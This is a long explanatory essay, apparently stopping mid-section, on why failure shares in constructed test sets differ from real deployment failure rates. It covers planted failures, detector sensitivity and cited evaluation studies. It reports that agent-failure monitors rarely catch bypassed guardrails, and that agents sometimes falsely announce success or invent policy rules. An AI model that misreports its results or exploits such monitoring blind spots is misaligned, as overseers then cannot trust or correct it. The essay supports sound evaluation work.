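# Synthetic Test Sets and the Real-World Frequency of Language Model Failures

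## Two questions about a failure: can it be seen, and how often does it happen?

Companies use large language models, which are programs that generate text in reply to text, to answer customers, write software and search their records. Many of the models' mistakes recur in a recognisable form, such as inventing a company policy or misreporting what a software tool returned. A recognisable kind of mistake like this is called a *failure mode*. People who run a model, or who decide whether to release one, usually want to know whether anybody would notice such a failure when it happened, and how often their users would meet it.

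Evaluators tend to study both questions with the same set of inputs, which they write, generate or pick. They run the model on these inputs and count the failures. Such a set is a *constructed test set*, not a random sample of real use. It works well for finding out whether anyone can spot a failure but poorly for finding out how common the failure is, because whoever built the set also decided how many difficult inputs to include. Both results are percentages, so it is easy to mistake the failure rate in a test for the failure rate in real use.

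### An invented support assistant

Suppose a company's customer-support assistant, built on a language model, handles 1,000,000 conversations a month. The company gives the assistant its policy documents and expects it to answer from them. Occasionally the assistant invents a refund rule and tells a customer, for example, that opened headphones qualify for a refund within 60 days.

The inputs that reach the assistant from real customers are its *production traffic*. The conversations fall into three types, according to what the policy documents contain:

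- The documents cover the question. A sound reply repeats the rule they give.
- The documents are silent on the question. A sound reply admits this, or passes the customer to a member of staff.
- The documents contradict each other: an old returns page allows 30 days and a newer one allows 14. A sound reply points out the conflict or, again, passes the customer on.

The assistant can invent a rule in any of these conversations. Where two pages conflict, it may split the difference and offer 22 days, which appears on neither page. Inventions are presumably more common where the documents don't contain the answer than where they do. Even if this guess about the assistant is right, we still don't know how many customers ask about things the documents omit. The *traffic mix* is the share of production traffic that each type makes up.

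### Closed worlds

An evaluator cannot easily tell whether a reply about a real company contains an invented rule, because the rule might be in a memo the evaluator never saw. Evaluators avoid this problem by using a *closed-world corpus*, a test set built around a bounded, usually fictional world. They know all the facts of that world, so they can label every output right or wrong.

The name comes from databases and formal logic. *ClosureBench* (Belardinelli, Corradini and Leonesi, 2026) illustrates the idea with a record of a software service. The record shows that the service passed its tests but contains nothing about approval for release. Under the open-world assumption, the approval remains unknown. Under the *closed-world assumption*, anything that is neither in the record nor derivable from it counts as false, so the service has no approval. A local version applies the closed-world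 assumption only to some subjects. For example, an evaluator of the support assistant could declare the list of refund rules complete without claiming the same for delivery times. Any refund rule outside the list would then count as an invention, while an unlisted delivery time would only be unconfirmed.

The model under test may not interpret missing information in the same way, even when told how to. Belardinelli and colleagues told six models which rule applied and looked at the scenarios where the rule changes the correct answer. The weakest model answered every version correctly in about 18% of these scenarios, and the strongest in about 99%. A common error was to answer "unknown" when the model had been told that the relevant list was complete.

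Closed worlds also let an evaluator use *planted failures*, which are failures, or conditions that trigger them, inserted on purpose with their type and location recorded. Lee (2026), in *Business Truth, not SQL Accuracy*, built two synthetic company databases and wrote 400 tasks about them for assistants that turn business questions into database queries. Some questions had two valid readings, some had no answer in the data, and some depended on a column that had since been renamed. Lee describes these conditions as "designed in rather than hoped for", and accepts a loss of realism in exchange. In roughly half the tasks, the right response is to ask for clarification, abstain or refuse. That proportion reflects Lee's design and is not an estimate of how common such questions are in an actual company.

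### What it takes to see a failure

*Observability* is whether the available records are enough to detect and identify a failure when it happens. These records may be the conversation text, logs, a step-by-step trace of the system's actions, or signals from inside the model. In the case of database queries, Lee's subject, a query that does not run produces an error message that everyone sees. But if the query runs and returns a plausible but wrong number, that number ends up on a manager's dashboard with no sign of trouble in the output.

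An invented refund rule is like the plausible wrong number in that it looks just like a real one. A reviewer who has only the transcript cannot tell them apart, but one who also has a complete set of policy documents can. To catch a misreported tool result, the reviewer would need the log of what the tool returned. Observability therefore depends on both the failure and the available records, so a company can improve it by keeping better records, without changing the model.

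A *grader* is the person, program or model that reads the records and decides whether an output contains the failure, and graders make errors. In Lee's figures, for example, 14 of the 86 answers that passed the system's automatic checks during development were wrong. Because graders can be wrong, Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, insists on separating an actual failure from the judgement about it.

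### Two denominators

The surest way to keep detection and frequency apart is to ask what each one divides by.

Detection is usually measured by *sensitivity*, the share of real failures that a grader or detector flags. For the support assistant, the denominator includes only the conversations in which it invented a refund rule. Sensitivity could be the same whether there were ten of those in a month or ten thousand. An evaluator can measure it directly by planting invented rules in test conversations and calculating the share that gets flagged, provided that the planted rules resemble those the assistant invents unprompted.

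How often a failure happens is measured by its *deployment failure rate*, or prevalence, which is the share of all production turns, conversations or users in which it occurs. For the support assistant, the denominator is all 1,000,000 conversations, including the many in which nothing goes wrong. Planting more failures does not help measure this rate. Customers may never encounter a failure that a detector catches reliably, or may often encounter one that every available detector misses.

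A failure rate also needs a stated unit. If the assistant invents a rule in one reply of a ten-reply conversation, it has failed in 10% of replies but 100% of conversations. Zhao defines the unit in advance for a similar support service. A conversation starts with a new billing dispute and ends when the customer gets an adequate answer, is handed over to staff, gives up, or reaches a length limit. An evaluator also has to decide beforehand whether a hand-over counts as a failure. Without such rules, two evaluators can correctly report different rates for the same traffic. For the refund rule, the unit here is the conversation.

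### The formula

A deployment failure rate has two ingredients. One is the traffic mix. The other is the *conditional failure rate*, which is how often the model fails on one given type of input. To get the deployment failure rate, take each type of input, multiply its share of the traffic by the model's failure rate on that type, and add up the results:

R = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₙfₙ

R is the deployment failure rate, wᵢ is the share of traffic in type i, and fᵢ is the conditional failure rate on that type. The types must not overlap and must include all the traffic, so that the shares add up to one. The support assistant has three terms, one each for conversations where the documents cover the question, don't mention it, or contradict each other.

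The f's depend on the assistant, meaning the model together with its instructions and documents, while the w's depend on the customers. If the company launches a product and forgets to write a returns policy for it, more conversations will fall into the silent type, and R will probably rise even though nobody has changed the assistant. A constructed test set can help estimate the f's, but it contains no information about the w's because the evaluator chose its mix of conversation types.

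Each f is an average over all the ways customers phrase a question of that type, so a test set with the right types of question in the wrong phrasing can still give a wrong conditional rate. Zhao cites an experiment by Sclar and colleagues on an older model, LLaMA-2-13B, in which changing a prompt's format without changing its meaning moved accuracy by up to 76 percentage points.

In *Theory of System Reliability Based on Components*, Hamlet, Mason and Woit used the same weighted sum for ordinary software components, written in terms of success instead of failure. The developer of a component cannot know how its buyers will use it, so they proposed that the developer measure and publish a failure rate for each class of input. Each buyer could then weight those rates according to their own use. A laboratory that sells one model to many companies is in much the same position as the component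 developer.

### Debug testing and operational testing

Software engineers distinguished finding failures from estimating reliability well before anyone deployed a chatbot. Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues (1998), in *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability*, call the two activities debug testing and operational testing. A debug tester picks the inputs most likely to break the program, so that programmers can fix it. An operational tester draws inputs at random, in the proportions expected in real use, and observes any failures.

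Operational testing needs a description of real use, called an *operational profile*, which lists what users ask of a system and the probability of each request. *The Operational Profile* (Musa, 1996) dates the concept to a 1987 book by Musa and co-authors, who wanted tests realistic enough for the resulting reliability figures to reflect actual use. Slides by Musa (1999) give the example of a telephone service that forwards calls: an answered voice call to a customer without a pager has probability 0.18, an unanswered one has 0.17, a fax call has 0.15, and the remaining entries bring the total to one. The traffic mix of the support assistant is a coarse operational profile with three entries.

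The standard account of how to draw up such a profile is Musa (1993), *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering*. Musa supports the method with an argument rather than an experiment. Managers sometimes stop testing early to meet a deadline. If testers have followed the profile, they will by then have tested the most-used operations the most, and the program will be about as reliable as the available time allowed.

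Frankl and colleagues asked whether this is in fact the better way to make a program reliable, and answered with mathematics. In their model each possible input has a probability of turning up in real use, and the program either fails on it or does not. The failure probability is the sum of the probabilities of all the failing inputs. This is the formula for R at its finest grain, where every input is its own type and every conditional rate is zero or one. (A language model can answer the same input differently on different occasions, so its rates can lie in between.)

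They then grouped the failing inputs into regions, each of which a single repair would remove. A region has a *failure rate* q, the probability that a real use lands in it, and a *detection rate* d, the probability that a debug test does. When testers choose their inputs by anything other than the operational profile, the chance of hitting a region "bears no necessary relation" to the chance that users hit it. After T tests, with every discovered region repaired, the expected failure probability that remains is

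q₁(1 − d₁)^T + q₂(1 − d₂)^T + … for debug testing, and

q₁(1 − q₁)^T + q₂(1 − q₂)^T + … for operational testing.

Each term is the harm a region does in use, multiplied by the chance that the tests missed it. Debug testing does better if its detection rate exceeds the failure rate in every region. It can do much worse if it keeps hitting regions that users almost never enter. Frankl and colleagues call this the "debugger's nightmare", in which the tester finds bug after bug but the program gets no better for its users.

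In one example from Frankl and colleagues, a program has one large failure region, hit by 1% of uses, and five small ones, each hit by 0.1%. The aim is to reduce the failure rate from 1.5% to 1% or less with six tests. A debug tester who has a 50% chance of hitting each small region, and one try at the large one, has a 97% chance of finding at least one failure, compared with 9% for an operational tester. Yet the debug tester reaches the target only 4.1% of the time, against 5.8% for the operational tester. Frankl and colleagues admit that the example is somewhat contrived, and they found other cases in which debug testing does better. But debug testing could not demonstrate how reliable the repaired program was in any of their cases.

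Records from real software suggest that repairing many rare faults can prevent fewer failures than repairing one that causes failures more often. Zhao cites a study by Adams of nine large IBM products, in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure on average once in roughly 5,000 years of use. By Zhao's rough arithmetic, repairing a hundred of these faults prevents 0.02 failures a year, while repairing one fault that causes a failure every five years prevents 0.2.

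The 1998 analysis assumes that testers notice every failure their tests provoke. That simplification was tolerable for a program with an exact specification, but it is much worse for an assistant whose invented rules read like real ones. Evaluators of language models therefore have to show that they can detect failures before any count of them means much.

Recent authors differ somewhat on how far a constructed test set can help assess reliability. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) argues that benchmarks, the standard public test sets, cannot be used to assess reliability, especially when the mix of users' requests differs from the benchmark's. GPT-4o scored 90.9% and 55.2% on the paper's two sets of reading-comprehension questions, and its estimated reliability changed substantially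 when only the assumed mix of the two sets was changed. A year later, Zhao, one of the co-authors, took the milder position that benchmark results may contribute if their sampling matches the intended use or if a justified argument connects the two. This position fits the formula better, since a test set can supply conditional rates even when its mix is wrong.

Some builders of test sets now state that their sets don't measure how often failures happen in real use. *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models* (2025) presents a collection of deliberately degraded images for testing models that interpret images, and describes it as "not an estimate of natural failure prevalence".

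## Building a closed test set and checking that failures can be detected

To test whether anyone would notice an invented refund rule, an evaluator needs conversations in which the rule is known to be invented, matching conversations in which it is real, and a private record of which is which.

### The procedure

1. Choose the failure modes. Describe each one precisely enough that two graders would agree on it, and note which record would reveal it. For the support assistant, the list might begin with inventing a refund rule and misreporting the order status that a lookup tool returned.
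2. Fix the world and its facts. Write the policy documents of a fictional shop and state on which subjects they are complete.
3. Plant each failure. The evaluator can edit a sound reply so that it contains an invented rule, which tests the detector. Alternatively, the evaluator can plant only the condition, for example by deleting the returns page, and see whether the assistant invents a rule. That tests the assistant, and someone still has to compare its replies with the documents to label them.
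4. Keep a matched run without the failure, with the same customer, question and documents.
5. Check that the failure fired and left a trace. If an edit silently fails to apply, the set contains a sound reply labelled as a failure, and a detector that rightly passes it will look worse than it is.
6. Remove everything from the detector's input that gives away the label, such as file names and markers left by the planting script.
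7. Run the detector on both versions. For each failure type separately, report its sensitivity, its false-positive rate on the matched runs, and its *localisation*, which is the share of failures for which it points to the right reply or component. Give every figure an interval.

Confidence intervals matter because sets of planted failures are often small. A detector that catches all 25 planted failures of one type has a measured sensitivity of 100%, but the exact 95% interval runs from 86% to 100%. If it raises no false alarm on 25 clean runs, its false-positive rate could still be as high as 14%.

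A fictional world is closed only if the model knows nothing about it beforehand. One way to check is to ask the questions without providing the documents. *ContinuousBench* (2026) reports this check for two collections of text. On the first, Geminon, small models answered about 1% of the questions correctly before training on the text and 88% to 96% afterwards. On the second, a collection of news, they answered 10% to 14% correctly before training.

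*Toward a Gricean Retreat* (2026) checks invented names by counting how often they occur in the Pile, the only text its test models were trained on. Depending on the type of fact, the median count was 112 to 1,989 for real names and 0 to 2 for invented ones. Few evaluators can search the training text of a commercial model. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore screens invented drug and disease names against medical databases and word lists, but notes that this cannot prove they are absent from the training data. An assistant can also guess some facts without using the documents. Many real shops allow 30 days for returns, so a fictional shop that allows 23 is a better test of whether the assistant used the documents.

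### What control makes possible

Because the evaluator made the change, the label comes free. Nobody has to read a transcript and argue over whether the rule exists.

Matched runs also isolate the cause. If two runs share the model, the question and the documents, and a tool is slow in only one of them, the slow tool explains any differences, provided that the system behaves the same way twice. Language models often behave differently from one run to the next. Seyedghorban, Klimov and colleagues (2026), in *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering*, present a tool that records a baseline run of a team of AI agents and then repeats the task with a chosen fault. They added a one-second delay to ChatDev, a system in which several agents write software together, and ran each of 30 tasks five times per condition. When they delayed a model call,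 the total slowdown had a mean of 48 seconds and a median of 14. A few runs evidently account for much of the mean, and ordinary variation between runs could also contribute. With a system like this, an evaluator needs several runs of each task without the fault to measure how much the runs vary on their own.

Control over the test set also makes rare failures easier to study. Suppose the support assistant misreports an order's status once in 100,000 conversations. The company would have about ten unlabelled cases a month, scattered among a million conversations, whereas an evaluator can plant fifty in an afternoon. However, planted failures may be easier to catch than the assistant's own. In *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026), monitors of agents' behaviour caught only one of three fabrications that had not been planted.

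### AgentChaosBench

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Agentic Executions Fail*, followed nearly all of these steps to build AgentChaosBench, which tests whether a program can diagnose a fault from the record of what an AI system did. They used five systems, one each for writing database queries, drafting books, writing social media posts, building web pages and assessing job candidates. Each system is a team of three to five agents that use tools and pass work to one another. All the agents ran on the same small model with randomness turned off.

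Zhang and colleagues placed interceptors between the agents and whatever they call, which could plant one of ten faults. They gave each of five systems five inputs and ran each input eleven times, once with each fault and once with none. This produced 5 × 5 × 11 = 275 *traces*, which are step-by-step records with the timing, status, input and output of each step. The faults are all in the agents' surroundings, such as a broken tool or a message that goes astray, whereas a failure like an invented refund rule comes from the model itself.

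Zhang and colleagues then compared every faulty trace with its clean counterpart to confirm that the fault had left the expected signal. A loop had to include at least three calls to the same tool with the same input, and an overflow had to produce an output more than 1.3 times the size of the clean one. Where the signal was missing, they repaired the planting mechanism and kept the case, because dropping such cases would have biased the set towards easy ones. Delays to hand-overs between agents still left only a faint signal. A 15-second delay to a hand-over changed the measured time by anything from −3 to +26 seconds, because the receiving agent's own work varies in length, while the same delay to a tool lengthened that step by a median of 15.0 seconds.

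The detectors received the traces without the labels, folder names or planting markers that would have revealed the fault. Raw traces have a median length of about 108,000 tokens (word fragments), so most detectors could read only a condensed version with one line per step. This version lists each step's duration, output size and number of repeats but does not mark anything as abnormal.

Five language models served as detectors. Each ranked the most likely of eleven answers (the ten faults and "no fault"), so a random guess is right about 9% of the time. The four smaller models, with up to 14 billion parameters, put the right fault first in 13.6% to 19.2% of the 250 faulty traces, and the strongest model, DeepSeek-v4-pro, did so in 24.8%. This table shows, for two of the detectors, how many of the 25 traces per fault had the right fault among the top three answers. The last row counts clean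 runs that the detector recognised as clean.

| Planted fault | What happens in the run | Qwen3-14B | DeepSeek-v4-pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool failure | A tool returns an error | 25 | 24 |
| Agent timeout | A hand-over between agents times out | 20 | 23 |
| Slow agent | Another agent's reply arrives about 15 seconds late | 13 | 7 |
| Slow tool | A tool's reply arrives about 15 seconds late | 9 | 11 |
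| Loop | An agent repeats the same tool call | 6 | 2 |
| Wrong tool | A call goes to a different tool | 5 | 3 |
| Wrong agent | A task goes to a different agent | 3 | 10 |
| Context overflow | An oversized response fills the model's input | 1 | 0 |
| Corrupted output | A tool's response has altered content | 5 | 4 |
| Guardrail bypass | A safety check passes a request it should block | 1 | 1 |
| No fault | Nothing | 24 | 22 |

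Detectors almost always catch a tool that returns an error and almost never catch a bypassed guardrail. This is the most useful result here, and a single average would hide it. The detectors are also bad at spotting loops, even though the evidence is in every loop trace. The audit found at least three identical calls in each, and the condensed version shows the repeat count, yet none of the five detectors found more than 12 of the 25 loops. A short rule that counts repeats would catch all 25, but Zhang and colleagues left rule-based detectors for later work, so nobody knows how often such a rule would wrongly flag clean runs.

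A detector that noticed a problem but named the wrong fault got no credit for that trace, so 24.8% is a lower bound on its sensitivity, the share of faulty runs it would have flagged. The true share may be much higher. Locating the fault was also hard. The best detector's first choice of component was right in 31% of the traces with a location label, and it got both type and location right in 22%.

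The test set has ten faulty conditions for each clean one, so 250 of its 275 traces are faulty. A program that called every trace faulty would be right 91% of the time. The smallest detector recognised only one of the 25 clean runs, but this has little effect on its overall accuracy because so few traces are clean. DeepSeek-v4-pro called three of them faulty, a false-positive rate of 12%. Zhang and colleagues report no confidence intervals, but the exact 95% interval for three out of 25 is 3% to 31%. The individual counts are also unstable. When Zhang and colleagues ran DeepSeek-v4-pro again, its first choice changed on 48% of the traces, although its overall accuracy changed by less than a percentage point.

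Zhang and colleagues then showed detectors the matched clean run alongside the faulty one. For the 14-billion-parameter model, the share of faults in the top three rose by 10.7 points overall, by 55 points for context overflow and by 35 points for a slow tool. Those two faults involve an abnormal size or duration, which is hard to recognise without knowing what is normal. For corrupted output the results fell by 5 to 15 points, since a plausible wrong value does not look like corruption even beside the right one. A company rarely has a matched clean run of a live conversation, so a production monitor would need some other record of normal behaviour to get the same benefit.

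The clean run did not help detect bypassed guardrails either. Zhang and colleagues explain that the guardrail passes a harmless request anyway, so the clean run and the run with the planted failure look alike. But a guardrail has nothing to block in a harmless request, so the planted failure would not be a real failure. The explanation also conflicts with their audit, which requires the guardrail to have passed a request that breaks the policy. A score of 1 out of 25 is therefore a reason to re-examine the planted cases as well as the detector.

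### Whether the records contain any evidence

An evaluator can also test the records without a detector. *Can Large Language Models Generate Observability-Aware Code?* (Tao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this for software written by AI models. Its *Fault Signals Rate* is the share of planted faults that leave explicit evidence in the logs. A "connection refused" message from a database counts as evidence that the database is down, but a routine line about an incoming request does not.

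Tao and colleagues had three models each write 200 networked systems from the same specifications, then planted 13 kinds of fault, such as stopping a database or shifting a clock. The log-based detection rates were 4.95%, 6.32% and 13.99% of the 1,615 faults intended for each model's systems. That total includes faults meant for systems that never started and so could not log anything. Among the systems that ran, the rates were 6.56%, 8.28% and 20.62%.

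Many of these systems logged plenty, but their logs rarely contained anything that would distinguish one failure from another. Faults that automatically produce an error message left evidence most often. A failing upstream service left evidence 27% of the time, compared with 1.3% for a shifted clock. Some of the shortfall may come from how evidence was measured. Tao and colleagues fixed the list of accepted signals in advance, so they may have missed valid ones, and a burst of processor load that slowed nothing down would leave no evidence because it did no harm. Giving the models guidance on what to log raised the lowest rate from 4.95% to 13.62%, but raised the other two by only 1.0 and 2.5 percentage points.

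The same ratio also works for the support assistant. The evaluator can plant 100 misreported order statuses and count how many a reader who knew what to look for could find in the stored records. If the company keeps only transcripts, the count is probably close to zero, and a better grader will not raise it.

Wu (2026) runs a system of AI agents that produces digests and analyses. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* describes its *observer*, a program that reads this output every day and looks for fluent text that conceals an internal error, such as an analysis of a "platform crisis" that the system had once written from an error page. Wu labelled 24 past incidents according to whether a reader of the output could have seen them. Three were fully visible to the observer and five partly. The other 16 had left no text for a user to read, for instance because a process had died silently, so even an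 observer that caught every failure visible to it would have missed two-thirds of the incidents.

In tests, the observer's fixed rules caught all six known cases, raised no false alarms on four sound outputs, and caught none of four cases for which Wu had written no rule. Because Wu derived the rules from known incidents, catching all six confirms that the rules work as intended but does not show how well they would catch new failures. With so few cases, the exact confidence intervals are wide: 54% to 100% for the detection rate on known cases and 0% to 60% for the false-positive rate.

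Wu added a check that other evaluators could copy. For each known case, Wu switched off the rule that was supposed to catch it and confirmed that the case then went undetected. Wu took this precaution because 67 checks in the same system had executed only empty strings for months without anyone noticing.

### When the grader sees only the text

Mason and Anand (2026) argue in *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* that a grader who sees only the model's text cannot detect some failures. For example, the grader cannot tell from a reply alone whether the model invented a refund rule, because the same reply would be correct if the shop's documents contained that rule. Adding more graders does not help if each one reads only what the previous one passed on.

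A companion result shows that, for any ε below one half, a model that sees only the question cannot meet both requirements of honesty: giving the right answer with probability at least 1 − ε where an answer exists, and abstaining with probability at least 1 − ε where none does. The question is identical in both situations, so the model's probabilities of answering and abstaining must be too. Meeting both requirements would make those two probabilities add up to at least 2(1 − ε), which is more than 1.

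The mathematics is sound, but the result for supervisors depends heavily on the assumption that checking the reply takes too much effort. That may be true of an obscure citation, but the argument doesn't apply to a refund rule, which supervisors can check with little effort by searching the policy documents.

An experiment also suggests that transcripts are weak evidence. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) studies agents that announce success when they have failed. It measures graders by *AUC*, the chance that a grader scores a random case of one kind above a random case of the other, where 0.5 is chance level and 1 is perfect. The experiment covered five AI judges and five prompting strategies on tau2-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, and included a version in which the judge had the full task specification. No combination exceeded an AUC of 0.65.

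Mason and Anand look for better evidence in the probabilities a model assigns to every possible next token as it writes. *Entropy* measures how spread out those probabilities are. It is near zero when one token dominates and high when many are plausible. The test used 200 questions and four open models of 4 to 8 billion parameters. Half the questions have known answers, and the other half have none because they concern things like invented people, future events and non-existent citations. Entropy separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.757, compared with 0.63 for answer length. No single feature of the text exceeded 0.70.

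Entropy does carry information, but Mason and Anand computed the 0.757 for answerable against unanswerable questions, not for right against wrong answers, so it does not measure how well entropy detects invented answers. Correct refusals and invented answers to unanswerable questions fall into the same group. Mason and Anand acknowledge that a confident refusal has low entropy, just like a confident correct answer. The direction of the signal is also unclear, since the paper in some places describes fabricated answers as having lower entropy and in others as having higher entropy.

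They also warn that entropy thresholds tuned on their evenly split set will not transfer directly to real deployments, where the proportions differ, and advise practitioners to recalibrate on data from their own field. With no checking, the models' responses were right 75.8% of the time, counting abstention as right for an unanswerable question. Mason and Anand write that this "establishes what unverified deployment looks like", which is hard to reconcile with their warning that real deployments have different proportions.

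The average accuracy of 75.8% on the test set cannot show how often the models would be right in real use, because half the test questions are unanswerable by construction and the accuracy on each half is unpublished. The two accuracies must add up to 151.6%, so either could be as low as 51.6% if the other is 100%. Suppose that 3% of the questions put to a real service are unanswerable. If the models' errors are all on unanswerable questions, the service's overall accuracy is 0.97 × 100% + 0.03 × 51.6% = 98.5%. If the errors are all on answerable questions, it is 0.97 × 51.6% + 0.03 × 100% = 53.1%.

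### How construction goes wrong

A detector can score well by picking up signs that a failure was planted instead of the failure itself. The tool from Seyedghorban and colleagues writes an attribute into the trace to record that it injected a fault, which helps with debugging but must be deleted before a detection test. Other cues are harder to remove. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, found that simple patterns account for much of the reported success in detecting agents' failures. Failed runs tend to be longer than others, and the step labeled decisive is usually the last. On failures whose decisive step they could confirm by replaying the run, always guessing the last step did little better than chance. An evaluator can guard against this by scoring a trivial rule, such as "flag the longest runs", alongside the detector.

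Test content can also leak into the system being tested. Lee found five phrases in the query assistant's hand-written synonym list that matched all 16 ambiguous test tasks but appeared in none of the development questions, so they could only have come from the test. Lee deleted them before the final run, but acknowledged that this could not undo design decisions already made with knowledge of the test.

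Sometimes an ordinary bug corrupts a test set. In *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora*, Ballı (2026) tried to measure how well AI judges tell a faithful answer from a made-up one in Turkish and English. A language model wrote the made-up Turkish answers, but the code that called it shared a five-token limit with the code that called the judges, which only had to reply "A" or "B". As a result, the made-up answers broke off after about two words.

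One judge then chose correctly 64% of the time in Turkish and 96% in English. The gap appeared with 50 items and remained with 500. It disappeared when a different model, whose calls had no such limit, wrote the made-up answers. Ballı took this for a real interaction between the judge and the model writing the answers, then read twenty of the items. In this set, 81% of the made-up answers began with a cut-off pleasantry such as the Turkish for "of course", and 12% repeated the faithful answer word for word, which left the judge no right choice. After Ballı gave the writing model its own limit, the judge's accuracy on that model's items rose from 61% to 100%.

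Ballı concludes that only reading the items exposed the fault, and that statistics on the judges' behaviour could not have. The second claim is convincing, but simple checks on the items would also have helped. A comparison of lengths had already found answers of two words from one author and about 45 from the other, and Ballı had explained the difference without looking at the text. A search for identical pairs would have flagged the 12%.

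Such checks are easiest when a script plants the failure by a fixed rule. Ballı made 50 further pairs by changing a number in a sentence, had the script skip the change in 20 of them, and found all 20 by comparing the two strings. An evaluator who changes the shop's 23 days to 60 can run the same check. When a language model writes the planted failures, Ballı recommends reading 15 to 20 raw items for each condition before computing any statistics. If a share p of the items is broken, the chance of seeing at least one in a sample of n is 1 − (1 − p)^n. Reading 15 items will almost certainly reveal a fault that affects 30% of the set, but will miss a fault that affects 10% about a fifth of the time.

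A large test set may contain very little information. *KinyaMed* (Bayizere, 2026) describes a test set for a program that sorts patients' messages in Kinyarwanda, a language of Rwanda, by urgency. A script generated all 17,942 rows from nine sentences by adding different greetings, time expressions and closing lines.

Rows from the same sentence tend to succeed or fail together, so they count for less than independent rows would. For n rows in groups of equal size m, the *effective sample size* is

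n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of two rows from the same sentence. With 17,942 rows in nine equal groups, a correlation of only 0.1 reduces the effective size to about 90, and a correlation of 1 reduces it to nine. The real groups are far from equal, as one sentence supplies 50.02% of the rows. If rows from one sentence always share the same outcome, the effective size is then at most about 3.6. Bayizere did not estimate ρ, but built a release check that counts distinct sentences, and it refused to give any verdict on this set.

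Bayizere gives two cases in which extra rows can add information: when the wrapping changes the grammar or content of the message, and when surface form is part of what the program has to judge. The variations also have to be ones that affect the program's output. In a sample of 200 inputs, putting the text in capitals changed the predicted urgency 31.5% of the time, but the generated data contained no capitalised rows, despite averaging 2,000 variants per sentence.

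Planted failures can also be correlated, which makes intervals that assume independence too narrow. The 25 traces for each fault in AgentChaosBench come from five systems, so the interval of 86% to 100% for a perfect score is too narrow if a detector tends to succeed or fail on a whole system at once. The effect was large in Lee's comparison of an assistant with a larger model. The assistant handled 23.7 percentage points more of the 80 test tasks correctly, with an interval from 11.2 to 37.5 when Lee treated the tasks as independent. But the tasks came from only ten templates, and when Lee resampled the templates instead, the interval ran from −12.5 to 56.2. If an evaluator uses 20 policy rules to create 400 planted inventions for the support assistant, the report should state both numbers and base its intervals on the 20 rules.

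## Why the share of failures in a test set is not a rate

Suppose the company's closed test set for the support assistant has correct labels and independent conversations, and the grader makes no mistakes. The set contains 1,000 conversations of each of three types. The assistant invents a refund rule in 0.1% of the conversations where the documents cover the question, 5% of those where they don't address it, and 40% of those where they contradict each other. That makes 451 failures in 3,000 conversations, or 15%.

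### One test result, many possible rates

If the company maintains its returns pages well, the documents might cover 97% of customers' questions, leave out 2.9%, and contradict each other on 0.1%. If the company has neglected the pages, the shares might be 80%, 15% and 5%. The table applies the same conditional failure rates to a million conversations in each case.

| Conversation type | Failures in 1,000 test conversations | Failures in a month, tidy pages | Failures in a month, neglected pages |
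|---|---|---|---|
| Documents cover the question | 1 | 970 | 800 |
| Documents are silent | 50 | 1,450 | 7,500 |
| Documents contradict each other | 400 | 400 | 20,000 |
| All conversations | 451 of 3,000 (15%) | 2,820 (0.28%) | 28,300 (2.8%) |

The assistant and the test result are the same in both cases, but the assistant gives customers invented rules ten times as often when the pages are neglected. Multiplying the test share by the month's traffic gives an estimate of about 150,000 invented rules, which is 53 times the actual number for the tidy pages and 5 times the actual number for the neglected ones.

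*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) samples 9,000 responses to 90 prompts from each model, averages the failure rates of the prompts, and multiplies the average by a service's query volume to get the expected number of incidents. It describes this as a direct estimate of operational risk "under realistic deployment conditions", and checks how the result changes with the definition of a failure. But the estimate also depends on the prompts. It would be right for a service whose users sent those 90 prompts in equal proportions, or for one where the model happened to fail at the same average rate for some other reason.

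Statisticians call a quantity *non-identifiable* when different values of it would produce the same data. The deployment failure rate, R, is non-identifiable from the test set because the test would produce the same 451 failures whether the pages in deployment were tidy or neglected. Since R is a weighted average of the conditional rates, the test results are consistent with any value from 0.1%, if the documents cover every question, to 40%, if every question meets a contradiction.

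A bigger test set does not narrow this range. With 3,000 conversations, the 95% confidence interval for the test share is roughly 14% to 16%. With three million in the same proportions, it would be about 15.0% to 15.1%, but the share still wouldn't describe any actual group of customers. The share also depends on how the evaluator divides the 3,000 conversations among the types. A set with 2,800 covered questions and 100 of each other type would produce about 48 failures, or 1.6%. A set with 2,800 contradictions and 100 of each other type would produce about 1,125, or 37.5%.

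A test with no failures has the same problem. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) shows that such a result puts an upper limit on the failure rate for inputs like those in the test, but not on the rate in use unless a further assumption links the two. The proof uses a case where all the failures occur on inputs that the test almost never includes but users almost always send. For the support assistant, a test of 1,000 covered questions has a 37% chance of finding no failures. The evaluator could then say with 95% confidence that the assistant fails on at most 0.3% of covered questions, but with neglected pages it would still be failing in 2.8% of all conversations.

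### The parallel with case-control studies

Medical researchers often work with deliberately unrepresentative samples. In a *case-control study*, they recruit people who have a disease (the cases) and people who don't (the controls), and compare what the two groups were exposed to beforehand. This is much cheaper than following a whole population until enough people fall ill.

In a hypothetical study of 500 sick people (cases) and 500 healthy people (controls), 300 of the cases and 100 of the controls had worked with a certain solvent. Half the people in the study are sick only because the researchers recruited them that way. Of the 400 people who worked with the solvent, 300 (75%) are sick, but that share also depends on how many controls the researchers recruited. If they had recruited 2,000 controls with the same rate of exposure, 400 of them would have worked with the solvent, and the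 share would have been 300 of 700, or 43%.

The *odds ratio* does not change with the number of controls. It is the odds of exposure among the cases divided by the odds among the controls:

- with 500 controls, (300/200) ÷ (100/400) = 6
- with 2,000 controls, (300/200) ÷ (400/1,600) = 6

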